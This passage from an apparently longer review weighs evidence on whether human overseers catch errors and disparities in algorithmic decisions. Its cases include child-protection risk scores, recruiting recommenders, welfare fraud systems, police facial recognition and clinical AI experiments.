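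The presumption of innocence is harder to study this way. Both studies count detaining a defendant or demanding bail as correct if he would otherwise have missed a court date, even if a text message reminder would have been enough. Comparing judges with an algorithm at the same release rate also takes that rate as given. If a city jails 17% of its defendants before trial when the law would justify only 5%, a judge who picks the riskiest 17% will outperform the algorithm and still detain most of them unlawfully.

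## Where have overseers reduced errors or disparities?

The strongest evidence for human oversight comes from child-protection agencies in two American counties and from a Danish recruitment firm. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, staff often departed from risk scores that a software fault had made too low, and they treated Black and white children more equally than the algorithm alone would have. The Danish recruiters contacted more women, relative to men, than their software recommended. Unlike most experiments on oversight, these studies followed professionals making real decisions, though only one was a randomised trial.

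### How the Allegheny tool works

When someone calls Allegheny County's hotline about a child who may be in danger, staff decide whether to send an investigator to the family. State law requires an investigation if the caller alleges abuse, but staff have a choice in most other cases, which mainly concern neglect. Since August 2016, the Allegheny Family Screening Tool has given them a risk score from 1 to 20 to help them make that choice.

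The first version of the tool, used until November 2018, estimated the chance that each child would be reported again within two years if the county did not investigate, and the chance that the child would enter foster care within two years if it did. It used county records, including the family's earlier contact with child protection, criminal history, mental-health treatment and use of public benefits. Staff saw only the highest score for any child in the family on either prediction, with no explanation. If the foster-care score was 18 or more, the software labelled the investigation "mandatory", although a supervisor could still decide against it.

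### Did staff notice when the score was wrong?

For a time, the tool's database queries wrongly returned zeros, so the tool calculated some scores as if part of a family's record did not exist. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) recalculated the scores with the correct data and compared them with the ones staff had seen. The data covered 11,802 calls on which staff had a choice.

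When the screen showed a score between 11 and 15, staff investigated almost 60% of the families whose correct score was higher and about 30% of the others. Investigators offered services to more than half of the families they visited whose correct score was higher, and to 15% of the others they visited. Staff had apparently recognised risks that the faulty score missed.

They were worse at spotting scores that were too high. They overrode 34% of all "mandatory" labels and 43% of those the software had applied by mistake, so they still accepted most of the mistaken ones. Overriding a correct label was not necessarily an error, because the score summarised a family's past and the caller might have described nothing that justified a visit.

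A score is "wrong" in this study if it differs from what the same algorithm would have calculated with the right data, which staff could look up themselves. The study therefore shows that people can make up for missing records, but not that they can tell when a correctly calculated score is misleading about a particular child.

Staff who ignored the score completely would also have seemed to correct it, because they would have investigated families with worrying records anyway. De-Arteaga and colleagues have some evidence that staff did not ignore it. Once the tool was in use, staff investigated 71% of the families who qualified for the "mandatory" label, up from 58%, while the overall rate stayed at about 45%. But among those families, staff were just as likely to investigate when the fault had produced a much lower score. They may have corrected the score very well, or it may have had little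 influence on them in these cases.

### Did staff reduce racial disparity?

Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2022), in *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*, calculated which children the county would have investigated if the tool had decided alone, assuming it would have chosen every child who scored 15 or more. They reported a gap in investigation rates between Black and white children of 20 percentage points under the tool alone, and 9 points in the decisions staff actually made. Because they compared investigation rates rather than errors, they didn't need to know which children were in danger.

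The county then told the researchers that it used different data for its own analyses, and sent them a new dataset. They repeated their work in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"* (Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues, 2022), with these results:

| Who decided | Black children investigated | White children investigated | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
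| Staff, before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 points |
| Staff, with the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 points |
| The tool alone (calculated) | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 points |

The racial disparity in investigation rates is also smaller for staff than for the tool alone if we measure it as a ratio instead of a difference. Black children were 1.16 times as likely as white children to be investigated when staff decided with the tool, and would have been 1.36 times as likely under the tool alone.

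The tool alone would have investigated 58% of all children, many more than staff did, but this does not appear to explain its larger gap. As a rough check, the new data show what would have happened if the county had investigated only the children with a "mandatory" label. They were about 26% of the total, many fewer than staff investigated, and the gap would have been 11.7 points, still larger than under staff decisions.

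The table also shows that staff decisions were barely more equal with the tool than before it. These figures suggest that the overseers kept the algorithm from adding a disparity but did little to reduce the existing one.

Cheng and colleagues also observed and interviewed staff, who said that they considered everything they knew about a family and adjusted for what they saw as the tool's limitations. GroupLens' blog post about the study, *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022), describes a case in which a worker checked the parents' criminal and medical records only for signs of drug abuse. The worker said that a prison sentence from ten years ago "has nothing to do with what's going on today". If more Black parents than white parents have old convictions, a worker who disregards them will narrow the racial gap even without thinking about race.

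Whether staff made better decisions is less clear. In the first analysis, the tool alone was right for 51.0% of children and staff for 46.5%, judged by the outcomes the tool was built to predict. With the new data, the tool was right for 48.4% and staff for 50.4%. Stapleton and colleagues no longer think their data show which was more accurate. They add that staff were trying to achieve something other than what the tool predicts, so this test does not measure how well staff met their own aims.

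A smaller racial gap does not show that each decision was right, because staff could narrow it by overlooking Black children who are in danger or by investigating white families who have done nothing wrong.

### Did the tool improve on what staff did before?

Evaluations of the Allegheny tool itself mostly measure the effect of the algorithm, not of oversight.

The county commissioned the first evaluation, Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince's *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool* (2019). It counted an investigation as accurate if it led to further action, and a decision not to investigate as accurate if nobody reported the child again within two months. According to Cheng and colleagues, accuracy rose for the children staff investigated and may have fallen slightly for the rest. The racial disparity in cases opened for services fell because the county opened more cases on white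 children, according to Allegheny County's *Impact Evaluation Summary of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2019). This is an improvement only if those children needed help. The National Coalition for Child Protection Reform (NCCPR, 2019), a persistent critic of the tool, accepted that a disparity had fallen but objected to how it fell.

The latest evaluation, *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2026), used data from 2010 to 2020 and is more favourable. Before the tool was introduced, a call about a Black child was 11 percentage points more likely to lead to an investigation than a call about a white child. The researchers estimate that the tool reduced this gap by 3.3 points, and reduced the gap in the share of children removed from home within three months by 1.7 points, or about half. They also found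 fewer needless investigations and fewer missed dangers for both Black and white children, although they identified these mistakes by whether the child was later removed from home.

A comparison over time can also reflect other changes. Allegheny County's *Impact Evaluation of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2023) attributes the smaller racial differences to the tool and "surrounding policy and practice changes". For removals, Rittenhouse and colleagues partly addressed this problem by using abuse allegations, which the county always investigates, as a comparison group. Their result was similar. Two of the three researchers helped develop the tool.

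The improvement came mainly from families with the highest scores, for whom investigation had become the default. The disparity therefore fell most where the tool most constrained staff, which makes the result harder to credit to human discretion. This does not contradict Cheng and colleagues, because the tool and the staff could each have reduced some of the other's bias. Rittenhouse and colleagues dismiss the earlier comparison with the tool alone as "purely theoretical", since the county never meant the tool to work without supervision, but nobody can measure the effect of oversight without some comparison of that kind.

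### A randomised trial in Colorado

*Better Together? A Field Experiment on Human-Algorithm Interaction in Child Protection* (Grimon and Mills, 2026) reports a trial in a large Colorado county where child-protection staff could see a risk score for only some families, chosen at random. The trial ran from November 2020 to March 2022 and covered 4,681 children. Teams of about five people met each weekday morning to decide which families to investigate. The score, from 1 to 20, predicted whether a child would enter foster care within two years. It was based mainly on the family's earlier contact with child protection and did not use the new allegation.

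That division of information matters because state law requires an investigation if a caller clearly alleges sexual abuse, even if the child has no history and scores 1. The team also should not investigate a new allegation that does not amount to abuse or neglect, even if the child has a long history and scores 20.

Teams investigated about 30% of families whether or not they could see the score, and they did not investigate high-scoring children more often when they could see it. Still, they seem to have chosen better which families to investigate when they had the score. Marie-Pascale Grimon and Christopher Mills combined six kinds of hospital visit associated with maltreatment into an index of harm. The index was 0.05 standard deviations lower for children whose scores the teams could see, and hospital visits for injuries were 21% lower.

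These results are encouraging but uncertain. If the tool had no effect, chance would produce a difference in the index at least this large 4.6% of the time, and a difference in injuries 6.8% of the time. The researchers had chosen the six measures in advance, but not how to combine them. When they instead counted visits in these categories, the reduction was 13%, and chance would produce a difference at least that large 10% of the time.

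The findings on race are based on even less evidence. Without the score, teams were 60 percentage points more likely to investigate low-scoring Black children than other low-scoring children. With it, the rates were similar. But the trial included only 170 Black children, and some of the groups in this comparison may have had as few as 23. The score also appeared to halve differences in harm by race, ethnicity, sex and income, but those reductions were not statistically significant. Earlier versions of the paper reported a highly significant result, which the researchers now attribute to a software error.

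These findings concern only the effect of the algorithm, because the law did not allow it to decide alone for any group of children. To estimate the effect of oversight, Grimon and Mills ranked the children in the group without scores by risk and supposed that the county had investigated the riskiest 30%. They tried a range of values for how much an investigation would have helped children whom staff had passed over, because nobody knows the true value. For children whom staff had chosen but the algorithm would not have, they assumed that skipping the investigation would have done no harm, which favours the algorithm.

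Even on that generous assumption, children did slightly better under staff with the score than under the algorithm alone, unless investigations are implausibly effective. The difference was not statistically significant, so it only weakly supports the claim in the paper's abstract that the combination "would outperform" automation in reducing harm. The evidence on equal treatment is stronger. Using the algorithm alone would have led to investigations of significantly more Hispanic and low-income children than staff investigated without it. There was no sign that this would have protected them better than staff using the score did.

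### Recruiters who found more women

Recruiters at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, search more than 180,000 CVs for people to contact about a vacancy. Since 2023, software has first shown them 100 recommended candidates, whom they can review or ignore. For *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, Mesut Kaya and Toine Bogers analysed 58,765 jobs that recruiters completed between April 2023 and July 2025. Search results hid candidates' names, photos and gender. The researchers used the gender candidates gave when registering, or inferred it from their first names.

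They measured fairness by conditional demographic parity, which requires men and women in the same pool of candidates, ideally equally qualified ones, to have the same chance of selection:

ratio = share of women in the pool who are selected ÷ share of men in the pool who are selected

A ratio of 1 means parity, and a lower one means that women had less chance of selection than men.

To assess the recommender alone, the researchers calculated the ratio as if Jobindex had contacted its highest-ranked candidates for each job, as many as the recruiter actually contacted. The result was 0.699. The table gives the ratios at each stage of the recruiters' work, from seeing a candidate's summary to opening the CV and contacting the person.

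| Stage | Recruiter ignored the list | Candidates from the list | Candidates from a search after the list | List and later search combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Viewed | 0.687 | 0.650 | 0.754 | 0.734 |
| Opened | 0.693 | 0.743 | 0.792 | 0.783 |
| Contacted | 0.813 | 0.791 | 0.876 | 0.854 |

Recruiters working alone treated men and women more equally than the recommender did, and recruiters who used both its list and their own searches came closest to parity. The best evidence for oversight comes from the 37,070 jobs in which recruiters reviewed the list. For those jobs, the ratio was 0.710 for the recommender alone, 0.791 for the people recruiters contacted from the list, and 0.854 for everyone they contacted, so reviewing the list accounts for part of the improvement.

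The advantage of the combination over recruiters alone is less certain. Recruiters decided when to use the list, often based on the industry and how difficult the job seemed, and the ratio ranged from 0.37 in telecommunications to 3.19 in hairdressing and personal care. If recruiters used the list more for jobs in which they tend to find women anyway, the combination would look fairer than it is. Kaya and Bogers also give the difference as 0.063, but their figures, 0.854 and 0.813, differ by 0.041.

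The pool is also a problem, because for these ratios it contained every CV available online, regardless of qualifications. A low ratio may therefore partly reflect a shortage of women in some occupations. When the researchers looked within 87 job categories, men were still over-represented among the people contacted in 85% of them. But the researchers did not repeat the comparison between recruiters, the recommender and the two combined within each category.

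Kaya and Bogers suggest that recruiters became fairer as they examined candidates more closely, perhaps because they were consciously or unconsciously looking for diversity. But recruiters could not see candidates' gender, so this explanation seems unlikely unless other details in the CVs revealed it. The recommender may also have learned bias from earlier decisions that recruiters made when they could see names and photos. If so, hiding those details may explain some of the improvement that Kaya and Bogers attribute to human review.

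The fairer lists did not discourage candidates, whose positive responses were, if anything, very slightly more common when the ratio was higher. But Jobindex does not know whom employers hired, so the study cannot show whether more women got jobs. Kaya works for Jobindex and was the only one of the two researchers with access to the data.

### What do these settings have in common?

In all three places, the overseers knew something that the algorithm did not use, or could check its data. Allegheny staff had the caller's account and the county's records, the Colorado teams had the new allegation, and the Danish recruiters could search the whole database. Experience may also have helped in Allegheny County. De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that staff there had learned to make these decisions before the tool arrived, and ask whether people hired later would do as well. Experience is a less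 likely explanation for the Colorado results because, according to Grimon and Mills, child-protection work in general has high turnover and staff with limited experience.

The overseers could also disagree fairly easily. Jobindex recruiters could skip the list, and Colorado managers encouraged teams to look at the score but trained them not to base decisions on it alone. Having enough time probably helped too. About a quarter of the Colorado discussions lasted at least 15 minutes, and the score helped mainly in these and other complicated cases. At Jobindex, fairness varied from month to month, and Kaya and Bogers think recruiters may have been less fair when busy.

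These conditions are plausible explanations, but none of these studies varied them to test this. De-Arteaga and colleagues say they could not, because they were studying past decisions. Grimon and Mills randomised access to the score, but every team had the same kind of training, information and authority. Racial and other gaps narrowed more on some measures when larger teams used the score, but the county did not randomly assign people to larger and smaller teams.

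Extra information and the freedom to use it are not enough for overseers to improve on an algorithm. The bail judges in the mid-Atlantic city had both, and most still did worse than their algorithm. The Colorado county had limited the information its algorithm used, partly to remind staff that their own judgment mattered. Including the new allegation might make the scores more accurate but also make staff less careful. The trial did not test which effect would be larger.

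## Do officials really review cases in live systems?

Officials using live systems often accept nearly every output, and some have done so within seconds. Trials like the one in Colorado are rare, so most of the evidence comes from audits, official inquiries, court cases and journalism. These sources can show how officials handled cases, but they are weaker evidence of whether review improved the decisions.

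### Profiling the unemployed in Poland

Between 2014 and 2019, every job centre in Poland had to use software that sorted unemployed people into three profiles. Before that, according to Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska's *What Makes an Ideal Unemployed Person?* (2020), staff judged for themselves who was in particular difficulty, using legal categories such as long-term unemployment and single parenthood. Critics thought this left staff too much discretion. Under the new system, a clerk interviewed each person at a computer, and the software turned the answers into a score, which determined their profile. One question, about the main obstacle to returning to work, had 22 fixed answers, according to Niklas's *Profiling the unemployed*. A third of unemployed people received profile III, which excluded them from most employment programmes.

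Clerks could change the profile, but a 2015 report from the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital-rights group, found that they did so in fewer than 1 in 100 cases.

The software was probably not accurate enough to justify officials agreeing with it 99 times out of 100. Sztandar-Sztanderska, Kotnarowski and Zieleńska (2021), in *Are the algorithms misleading?*, found that the data were unreliable, that the designers had misapplied a psychometric model, and that the formula reflected prior assumptions instead of the results of analysis. They do not show how many people received the wrong profile.

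*When a Human Says “No” to a Computer* (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, 2022) uses interviews, documents and statistics to examine why clerks who were critical of the algorithm still hesitated to override it. Its explanations include ambiguous policy, electronic surveillance, how managers passed policy on, and working conditions. Panoptykon's researchers also pointed to lack of time and fear of supervisors.

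Some clerks worked around the software without openly correcting it. A clerk who wanted to get a woman onto a training course could steer her towards a different one of the 22 answers. The software would then produce the profile the clerk wanted, and the statistics would record that the two agreed. The override rate therefore understates the clerks' influence. This kind of correction might help the woman, but it leaves no record for anyone to check, and another clerk could use the same method against her.

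### Scoring danger in Spain

In Spain, police use a system called VioGén to decide how much protection to give a woman who reports violence by a partner or former partner. An officer answers 35 questions, and the software returns one of five risk levels, from "unappreciated" to "extreme". At the lowest levels, police discreetly check on the woman from time to time. At the highest, they may give her an alarm button, track the aggressor or guard her home, according to AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence*.

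Officers keep the software's score in 95% of cases, according to a 2014 study. The figure is widely quoted, often from *The External Audit of the VioGén System* (2022) by Eticas, a group that audits algorithms. Eticas took it from the earlier study and had no access to VioGén's data. In one passage, Eticas also writes that 95% of officers left the score unchanged, which is a different claim. If a few officers made nearly all the changes, most women would have dealt with an officer who never made any.

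Under the rules Eticas describes, officers may raise a score but not lower it. This protects a woman from an officer who doesn't take her seriously. Officers could still override many scores, since 87% of active cases in 2021 were at the two lowest levels. But raising a score commits the police to more work, and the designers set the thresholds partly so that the number of women at each level would match the resources available to protect them.

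In 2022, Lobna Hemid reported her husband to police in Madrid, and VioGén rated her risk as low. The police accepted the rating and she went home with no further protection, according to The Star's *An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her* (2024). Her husband left custody the next day and killed her seven weeks later. Her case cannot show whether a more careful officer would have raised the score, because some women at low risk will be attacked even if the scores are accurate. To find out whether overrides protect women, researchers would have to compare later attacks on women whose scores officers raised with later attacks on women in similar danger whose scores officers did not change.

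Since 2015, Spanish law has required public bodies to arrange supervision and auditing of automated actions, but only if no human takes part, so the officer's involvement exempts VioGén. Eticas argues that a system whose scores officers leave unchanged 95% of the time should face independent audits too. The Star's *Spain overhauls domestic violence system after criticism* (2025) reported that the Spanish government announced a major overhaul of VioGén in January 2025, after officials faced questions about its effectiveness.

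### Reviewing without reasons or time

From 2013, the Dutch tax authority used a model to score childcare benefit applications for the risk of error or fraud. The model treated not having Dutch citizenship as a sign of risk. Applications with the highest scores went to an official for manual review, but according to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), the official was not told why an application had scored high.

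The caseworker in the housing-benefit example could clear the claimant because she knew the software had found a mismatch in the payroll records. A Dutch official knew only that something about a family had raised its score, so if the reason was the parents' nationality, even a diligent official could not see that and reject it. She might search the file until she found some other irregularity, such as a missing receipt, and that finding could look ordinary even though nationality had prompted the search.

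Amnesty's account is good evidence of what reviewers could see, but it doesn't measure how many of their decisions were wrong. The model and its reviewers also explain only part of the scandal. A parliamentary inquiry in 2020 condemned the authorities for applying the law harshly and demanding large repayments from parents over small mistakes, a policy that would have hurt families even if a person had picked every case.

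Doctors at Cigna, one of the largest American health insurers, apparently refused claims without opening patients' files, although they could have opened them. In 2023 ProPublica, an investigative news organisation, reported that the doctors had refused more than 300,000 claims for payment over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. The figures came from company documents, and former employees described the same practice. *Cigna physicians deny claims en masse without reading them*, published by Becker's, repeats one doctor's remark: "We literally click and submit." The doctor added that it took ten seconds to deny 50 claims.

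Cigna denied using the algorithm to reject claims without review, according to Managed Healthcare Executive's *What We're Reading*. When two members sued it in California, the company said that it used technology to verify the coding of claims, The Hospitalist reported. Cigna has also said that nobody is denied care because the check takes place after treatment, but patients could still be left with the bill.

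Comparing a billing code with a list may need no medical judgment, so 1.2 seconds could be enough to get the answer right, but the doctor's approval would then add no medical judgment. The documents are strong evidence of rubber-stamping, but they do not show how many of the refusals were wrong. Only a review of the files could establish that.

### Alerts on a London street

London's Metropolitan Police tested live facial recognition between 2016 and 2019. Cameras compared passers-by with a watchlist. When the software reported a match, officers compared the two photographs and decided whether to stop the person. Fussey and Murray attended the last six trials and followed each alert through to the identity check for their *Independent Report on the London Metropolitan Police Service's Trial* (2019). Unlike in Poland or Spain, the researchers therefore knew whether the software had been right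 about the people police stopped.

| What happened to the alert | Number |
|---|---|
| Officers judged it not credible | 16 |
| Officers judged it credible but lost the person in the crowd | 4 |
| Officers stopped the person, and the match was wrong | 14 |
| Officers stopped the person, and the match was right | 8 |
| Total | 42 |

Officers believed 26 matches were correct, but only eight were. Green uses these figures to state that officers judged matches correct three times as often as they were. That comparison counts the four people who disappeared as mistakes. Of the people police stopped, 64% were the wrong person.

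Even so, the officers improved on the software. If police had acted on every alert and found everyone, the known correct matches would have made up 19% of the stops, compared with 36% after review. Assuming all 16 rejected matches were wrong, the officers caught slightly more than half of the errors in cases with a known result. Some of these errors were easy to spot, such as two matches with a person of the wrong gender. But nobody checked the identities of the people officers let pass, and officers in the control room rejected at least one correct match, which colleagues on the street acted on anyway.

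At first, officers hardly reviewed the alerts. They accepted the first seven they were able to act on, and six were wrong. The next day they rejected six of nine. They had to decide while the person was walking away, sometimes with faulty radios or tablets. At the final trial, their policy was to intervene whenever people in the control room disagreed.

A correct match could also lead to an unjustified stop. The software correctly identified one person who was no longer wanted but was still on an outdated watchlist. Even a careful comparison of the two faces would not have revealed this error.

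Thompson (2019) reports in *MPS facial recognition system inaccurate in four out of five cases* that the Metropolitan Police attacked the findings. Forty-two alerts are too few to give a precise error rate, and the technology has improved since. In its report for the year to September 2025, the force counted ten false alerts among roughly 2,000, so officers now face the problem of rare errors.

### With and without an investigator in Michigan

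From October 2013 to August 2015, Michigan's unemployment agency used a computer system called MiDAS to accuse people of benefit fraud. The software decided some cases alone and referred others to an investigator. The state later re-examined both groups of cases and published the results in the Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017).

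| Who made the original finding | Findings re-examined | Share reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Software alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| Software, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

An error rate of 93% is better known, but it comes from an earlier and smaller review, which Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) covered.

The error rate was half as high in cases that involved investigators, but the investigators may not be the reason, because the two groups of cases were different to begin with. According to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *UIA reviewing remaining cases of potential fraud identified by computer* (2017), the cases that involved staff had also involved contact with the claimant. The Associated Press (2017) reported a lawsuit alleging that in other cases the software sent questions to online accounts and found against people who did not answer because they never saw them.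 A claimant who replies gives the agency facts that could make the finding more accurate, no matter who reads the reply.

The review also covered only people who had received a penalty, so the table omits accusations that investigators examined and dropped, including any wrong ones they caught. The investigators may have done even better than the figures imply, but more probably, many of the cases they received were stronger from the start. If 85% of the accusations they received had also been wrong, they would have had to drop about 62,000 cases, in addition to the 22,589 they confirmed, to bring the share down to 44%, even if they dropped only wrong ones.

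According to the state, people in most of the reversed cases had received money they were not entitled to but had not intended to cheat. The reversals show that the agency wrongly accused them of fraud, which carried a penalty, not that it owed them the benefit. The review also left out 4,955 findings that claimants had already challenged on appeal.

The investigators' involvement did not prevent almost 10,000 false findings of fraud. Part of the reason is that the agency averaged people's wages over a whole quarter. It had done so in 72% of the reversals among cases with staff involvement, according to interim figures in the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017). Suppose a man earns $6,000 in the first six weeks of a quarter, loses his job and claims benefit for the other seven. Averaging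 makes it look as if he earned about $460 in every week of his claim and hid it. An investigator who followed the agency's method would have confirmed the accusation, even if she read the file carefully.

Other mistakes were easier to avoid. Fraud requires an overpayment, but in 5% of the reversals the agency had not overpaid the claimant.

The remedy in Michigan was more human review. The agency stopped letting the software decide fraud cases alone in August 2015, and in January 2017 a federal judge halted collection from the people affected until staff had reviewed each case. By then the US Department of Labor had also disallowed the averaging method as proof that someone had worked while claiming benefits. Any later improvement could be due to the reviewers, the ban on averaging or both.

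### Removing the checks in Australia

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, used a similar calculation. It compared welfare recipients' declared income with their annual tax records, and often calculated debts by spreading the annual figure evenly over the year's fortnights. Officials had previously investigated discrepancies themselves, for instance by asking employers for payslips, but under Robodebt recipients had to prove that they did not owe the money. In 2023 a royal commission, Australia's most powerful form of public inquiry, condemned the scheme as neither fair nor legal.

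An inquiry of this kind can compel witnesses and documents, so it is excellent evidence of what officials knew and did. It can't isolate the effect of removing human checks, because in the same reform the government also relied far more on averaging, shifted the burden of proof and pursued many more people. An official told to average annual income would have demanded the same unlawful debts, and Michigan's investigators did much the same thing. The Australian case does show what people can contribute when their job is to obtain the missing payslips instead of approving the calculation.

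### More recent checks in Britain and Amsterdam

The UK's Department for Work and Pensions uses software to flag suspicious requests for advance payments of Universal Credit, the country's main working-age benefit. In 2024 it released an internal fairness analysis to the Public Law Project, a legal charity. The analysis found disparities by age, disability, marital status and nationality in whom the software wrongly selected for investigation. The department said it had no immediate concern about discrimination, partly because a person always makes the final decision. That reason holds only if caseworkers remove the disparities, and to show that they do, the department would have to compare the disparities before and after their review.

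British housing benefit figures suggest that some reviewers reject many flags. In 2024 the campaign group Big Brother Watch obtained data showing that about two-thirds of the claims marked high-risk by the Department for Work and Pensions' software turned out to be correct. But these claimants still had to go through an investigation, and the figures cannot show how many others wrongly lost money.

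In 2023 Amsterdam piloted Smart Check, a system that scored welfare applications to decide which ones needed investigating. A joint investigation by *MIT Technology Review*, Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper *Trouw*, published in June 2025, reported that the developers had adjusted the model to stop it wrongly flagging migrants too often. In the pilot it had new biases, against Dutch nationals and women, and it was no better than caseworkers at choosing whom to investigate. The city abandoned it, which fits Green's idea of institutional oversight. Stopping the project made applicants safer, but the pilot did not show whether caseworkers would have corrected the model's biases.

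### Why do officials go along with the output?

Workload is the most frequent explanation for cursory review. Polish clerks complained about it, and a study cited by Eticas found that Spanish officers relied on VioGén more when the pandemic gave them extra work. Debbie Day, a former medical director at Cigna, alleged that a dashboard recorded how long doctors spent on claims and that their speed affected their raises and bonuses. Cigna said it did not use the scores to track individual doctors, according to Managed Healthcare Executive. Institutions often buy software to save staff time, and checking its output properly would use up some of that time. The problem may grow as systems multiply. AUTO-WELF (2025), a research project on automated welfare, reports that caseworkers must regularly adjust to new systems while their tasks and responsibilities change.

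Officials can find it impossible to correct an automated result without seeing the reasons for it, as happened when Dutch officials could not see that nationality had raised a family's score. But giving reasons may not be enough. In the Dutch experiment on predictive policing, explanations did not change how much officers trusted the recommendations.

The evidence on fear of blame is thinner and comes mainly from Poland, where it rests partly on what clerks told interviewers. Whether this fear encourages or discourages overrides must also depend on which mistakes an institution punishes. A Spanish officer who leaves a score at "low" risks being blamed for a death, which ought to encourage overrides, yet officers rarely raised scores.

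Rules and screens can also make rejecting a recommendation more work than accepting it. The UK Home Office uses a tool called IPIC to recommend immigration cases for action. Training manuals that the campaign group Privacy International obtained in 2024 indicate that officials must write an explanation to reject certain recommendations but can accept them by clicking a button. The manuals do not show how often officials disagree with the tool. It is reasonable to require an explanation for a rejection, but a person facing removal from the country has at least as much interest in knowing why an official accepted a recommendation.

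Most of these causes lie outside the overseer's mind. *How Context Matters*, a 2025 study of the Polish system, argues that earlier research focused on people's cognitive limitations and neglected the policies, organisations, professional norms and technology around them. It covers only one algorithm in one country, but the other cases are consistent with its argument. Training can teach a clerk about automation bias, but it cannot give her more time for each case, change the law on wage averaging or make the software show the reasons for its results.

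## Can better design make oversight protective?

In experiments, some design changes have reduced but not eliminated reviewers' tendency to accept an algorithm's mistakes, as Green expected. Most of these experiments measured accuracy rather than equal treatment. Researchers can test changes to what reviewers see on screen fairly cheaply, but the case for changing how an agency organises their work, for example by giving them more time, rests more on argument.

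### Do explanations help people catch biased outputs?

An explanation shows an overseer which information led to an output, in the hope that she will notice bad reasons. The Dutch officials who reviewed childcare benefits had no such explanations.

Sarah Jabbour and colleagues tested this idea in a randomised study, published in 2023, of 457 doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states. The clinicians read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, looked at their chest X-rays, and judged whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. For most patients they also saw an AI model's assessment. The researchers had deliberately biased some of the models, for instance to rate pneumonia as very likely in anyone aged 80 or over, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*.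 Half of the clinicians also saw a heatmap showing which areas of the X-ray had influenced the model. A biased model's heatmap might highlight low bone density, which was irrelevant to the diagnosis.

Without AI, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time.

| What clinicians saw | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|
| Standard model, no explanation | +2.9 points |
| Standard model with heatmap | +4.4 points |
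| Biased model, no explanation | −11.3 points |
| Biased model with heatmap | −9.1 points |

The heatmaps recovered about two of the 11 points that clinicians lost to the biased models, and this could be due to chance. The 95% confidence interval runs from a further loss of 2.7 points to a gain of 7.2, so the heatmaps might still recover more than half of the loss. A heatmap shows which parts of an image influenced the model but not why. A clinician who sees a highlighted bone still has to work out that the model is responding to age.

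The study's main outcome was accuracy averaged across all patients. A model that predicts pneumonia in patients because they are old treats them unequally, but this average cannot show whether older patients received more wrong diagnoses than younger ones.

Explanations added little in another medical study, described in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*. Thirty-five neurosurgeons read brain scans with 82.5% accuracy on their own, 87.7% with an AI's predictions and 88.5% with both predictions and explanations. The gain from adding explanations was not statistically significant. Gaube and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Cecil and co-authors in which explanations did not reduce the harm from incorrect advice when people chose job candidates.

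Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kühl (2022), in *Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, measured equal treatment directly. They asked 600 members of the public to read 14 short biographies and decide whether each person was a professor or a teacher. Recruiters face a similar task when they use software to find candidates online. An AI recommended an answer for each biography. It made six mistakes that followed gender stereotypes, classing three female professors as teachers and three male teachers as professors.

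One group saw only the recommendations. The other two saw the same recommendations with the most influential words highlighted. For one of these groups, the highlights came from a model that relied on words related to the job, such as "faculty" and "kindergarten". For the other, they came from a model that relied on words related to gender, such as "husband" and "wife".

The explanations did not make participants more accurate. They were right about 59% of the time without explanations, 57% with the job-related words and 58% with the gendered words, differences that could easily be due to chance. The AI alone was correct for eight of the 14 people, or 57%.

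But the explanations did change how the mistakes were split between women and men. Without explanations, participants mistook women professors for teachers 41.3% of the time and men professors 21.9% of the time, a gap of about 19 points. When the screen highlighted gendered words, the gap fell to 9.7 points. Participants who saw those words considered the AI less fair, and people who considered it unfair overrode it more often, whether it was right or wrong. As a result, they mistook fewer women professors for teachers but more men professors. When the screen highlighted job-related words, the gap widened.

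In Gallaga's *When Should Humans Override AI?*, participants were 4.5 percentage points more likely to override an AI recommendation when the explanation highlighted gender than when it highlighted job-related words. The recommendations were identical, so participants were reacting to the mention of gender, not finding the AI's errors. A vendor could therefore make recruiters more willing to accept a biased system just by explaining it with words that look harmless. Schoeffer and colleagues warn that explanations can mislead people in this way.

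Even without explanations, the participants made the AI's decisions more equal. The AI alone would have demoted three of the four women professors and none of the three men. As in the Joint Research Centre's experiment, people seem to have reduced the disparity by disagreeing often rather than by recognising mistakes. The researchers chose biographies that produced stereotyped errors, so the size of this reduction is weak evidence about real recruitment.

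### Does it help to decide first?

Doctors sometimes use a checklist or a compulsory pause to stop themselves from settling on a diagnosis too quickly. Psychologists call these cognitive forcing functions, because they make people think carefully at the moment of decision. An overseer could do something similar by recording her own decision before seeing the algorithm's.

Software often shows its assessment before people make their own. RisCanvi, which officials in Catalonia use to predict whether prisoners will reoffend, displays its assessment and then offers buttons to confirm or change it. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) cites figures showing that officials disagree with RisCanvi 3.2% of the time, although only about two in ten of the prisoners it classes as high-risk reoffend.

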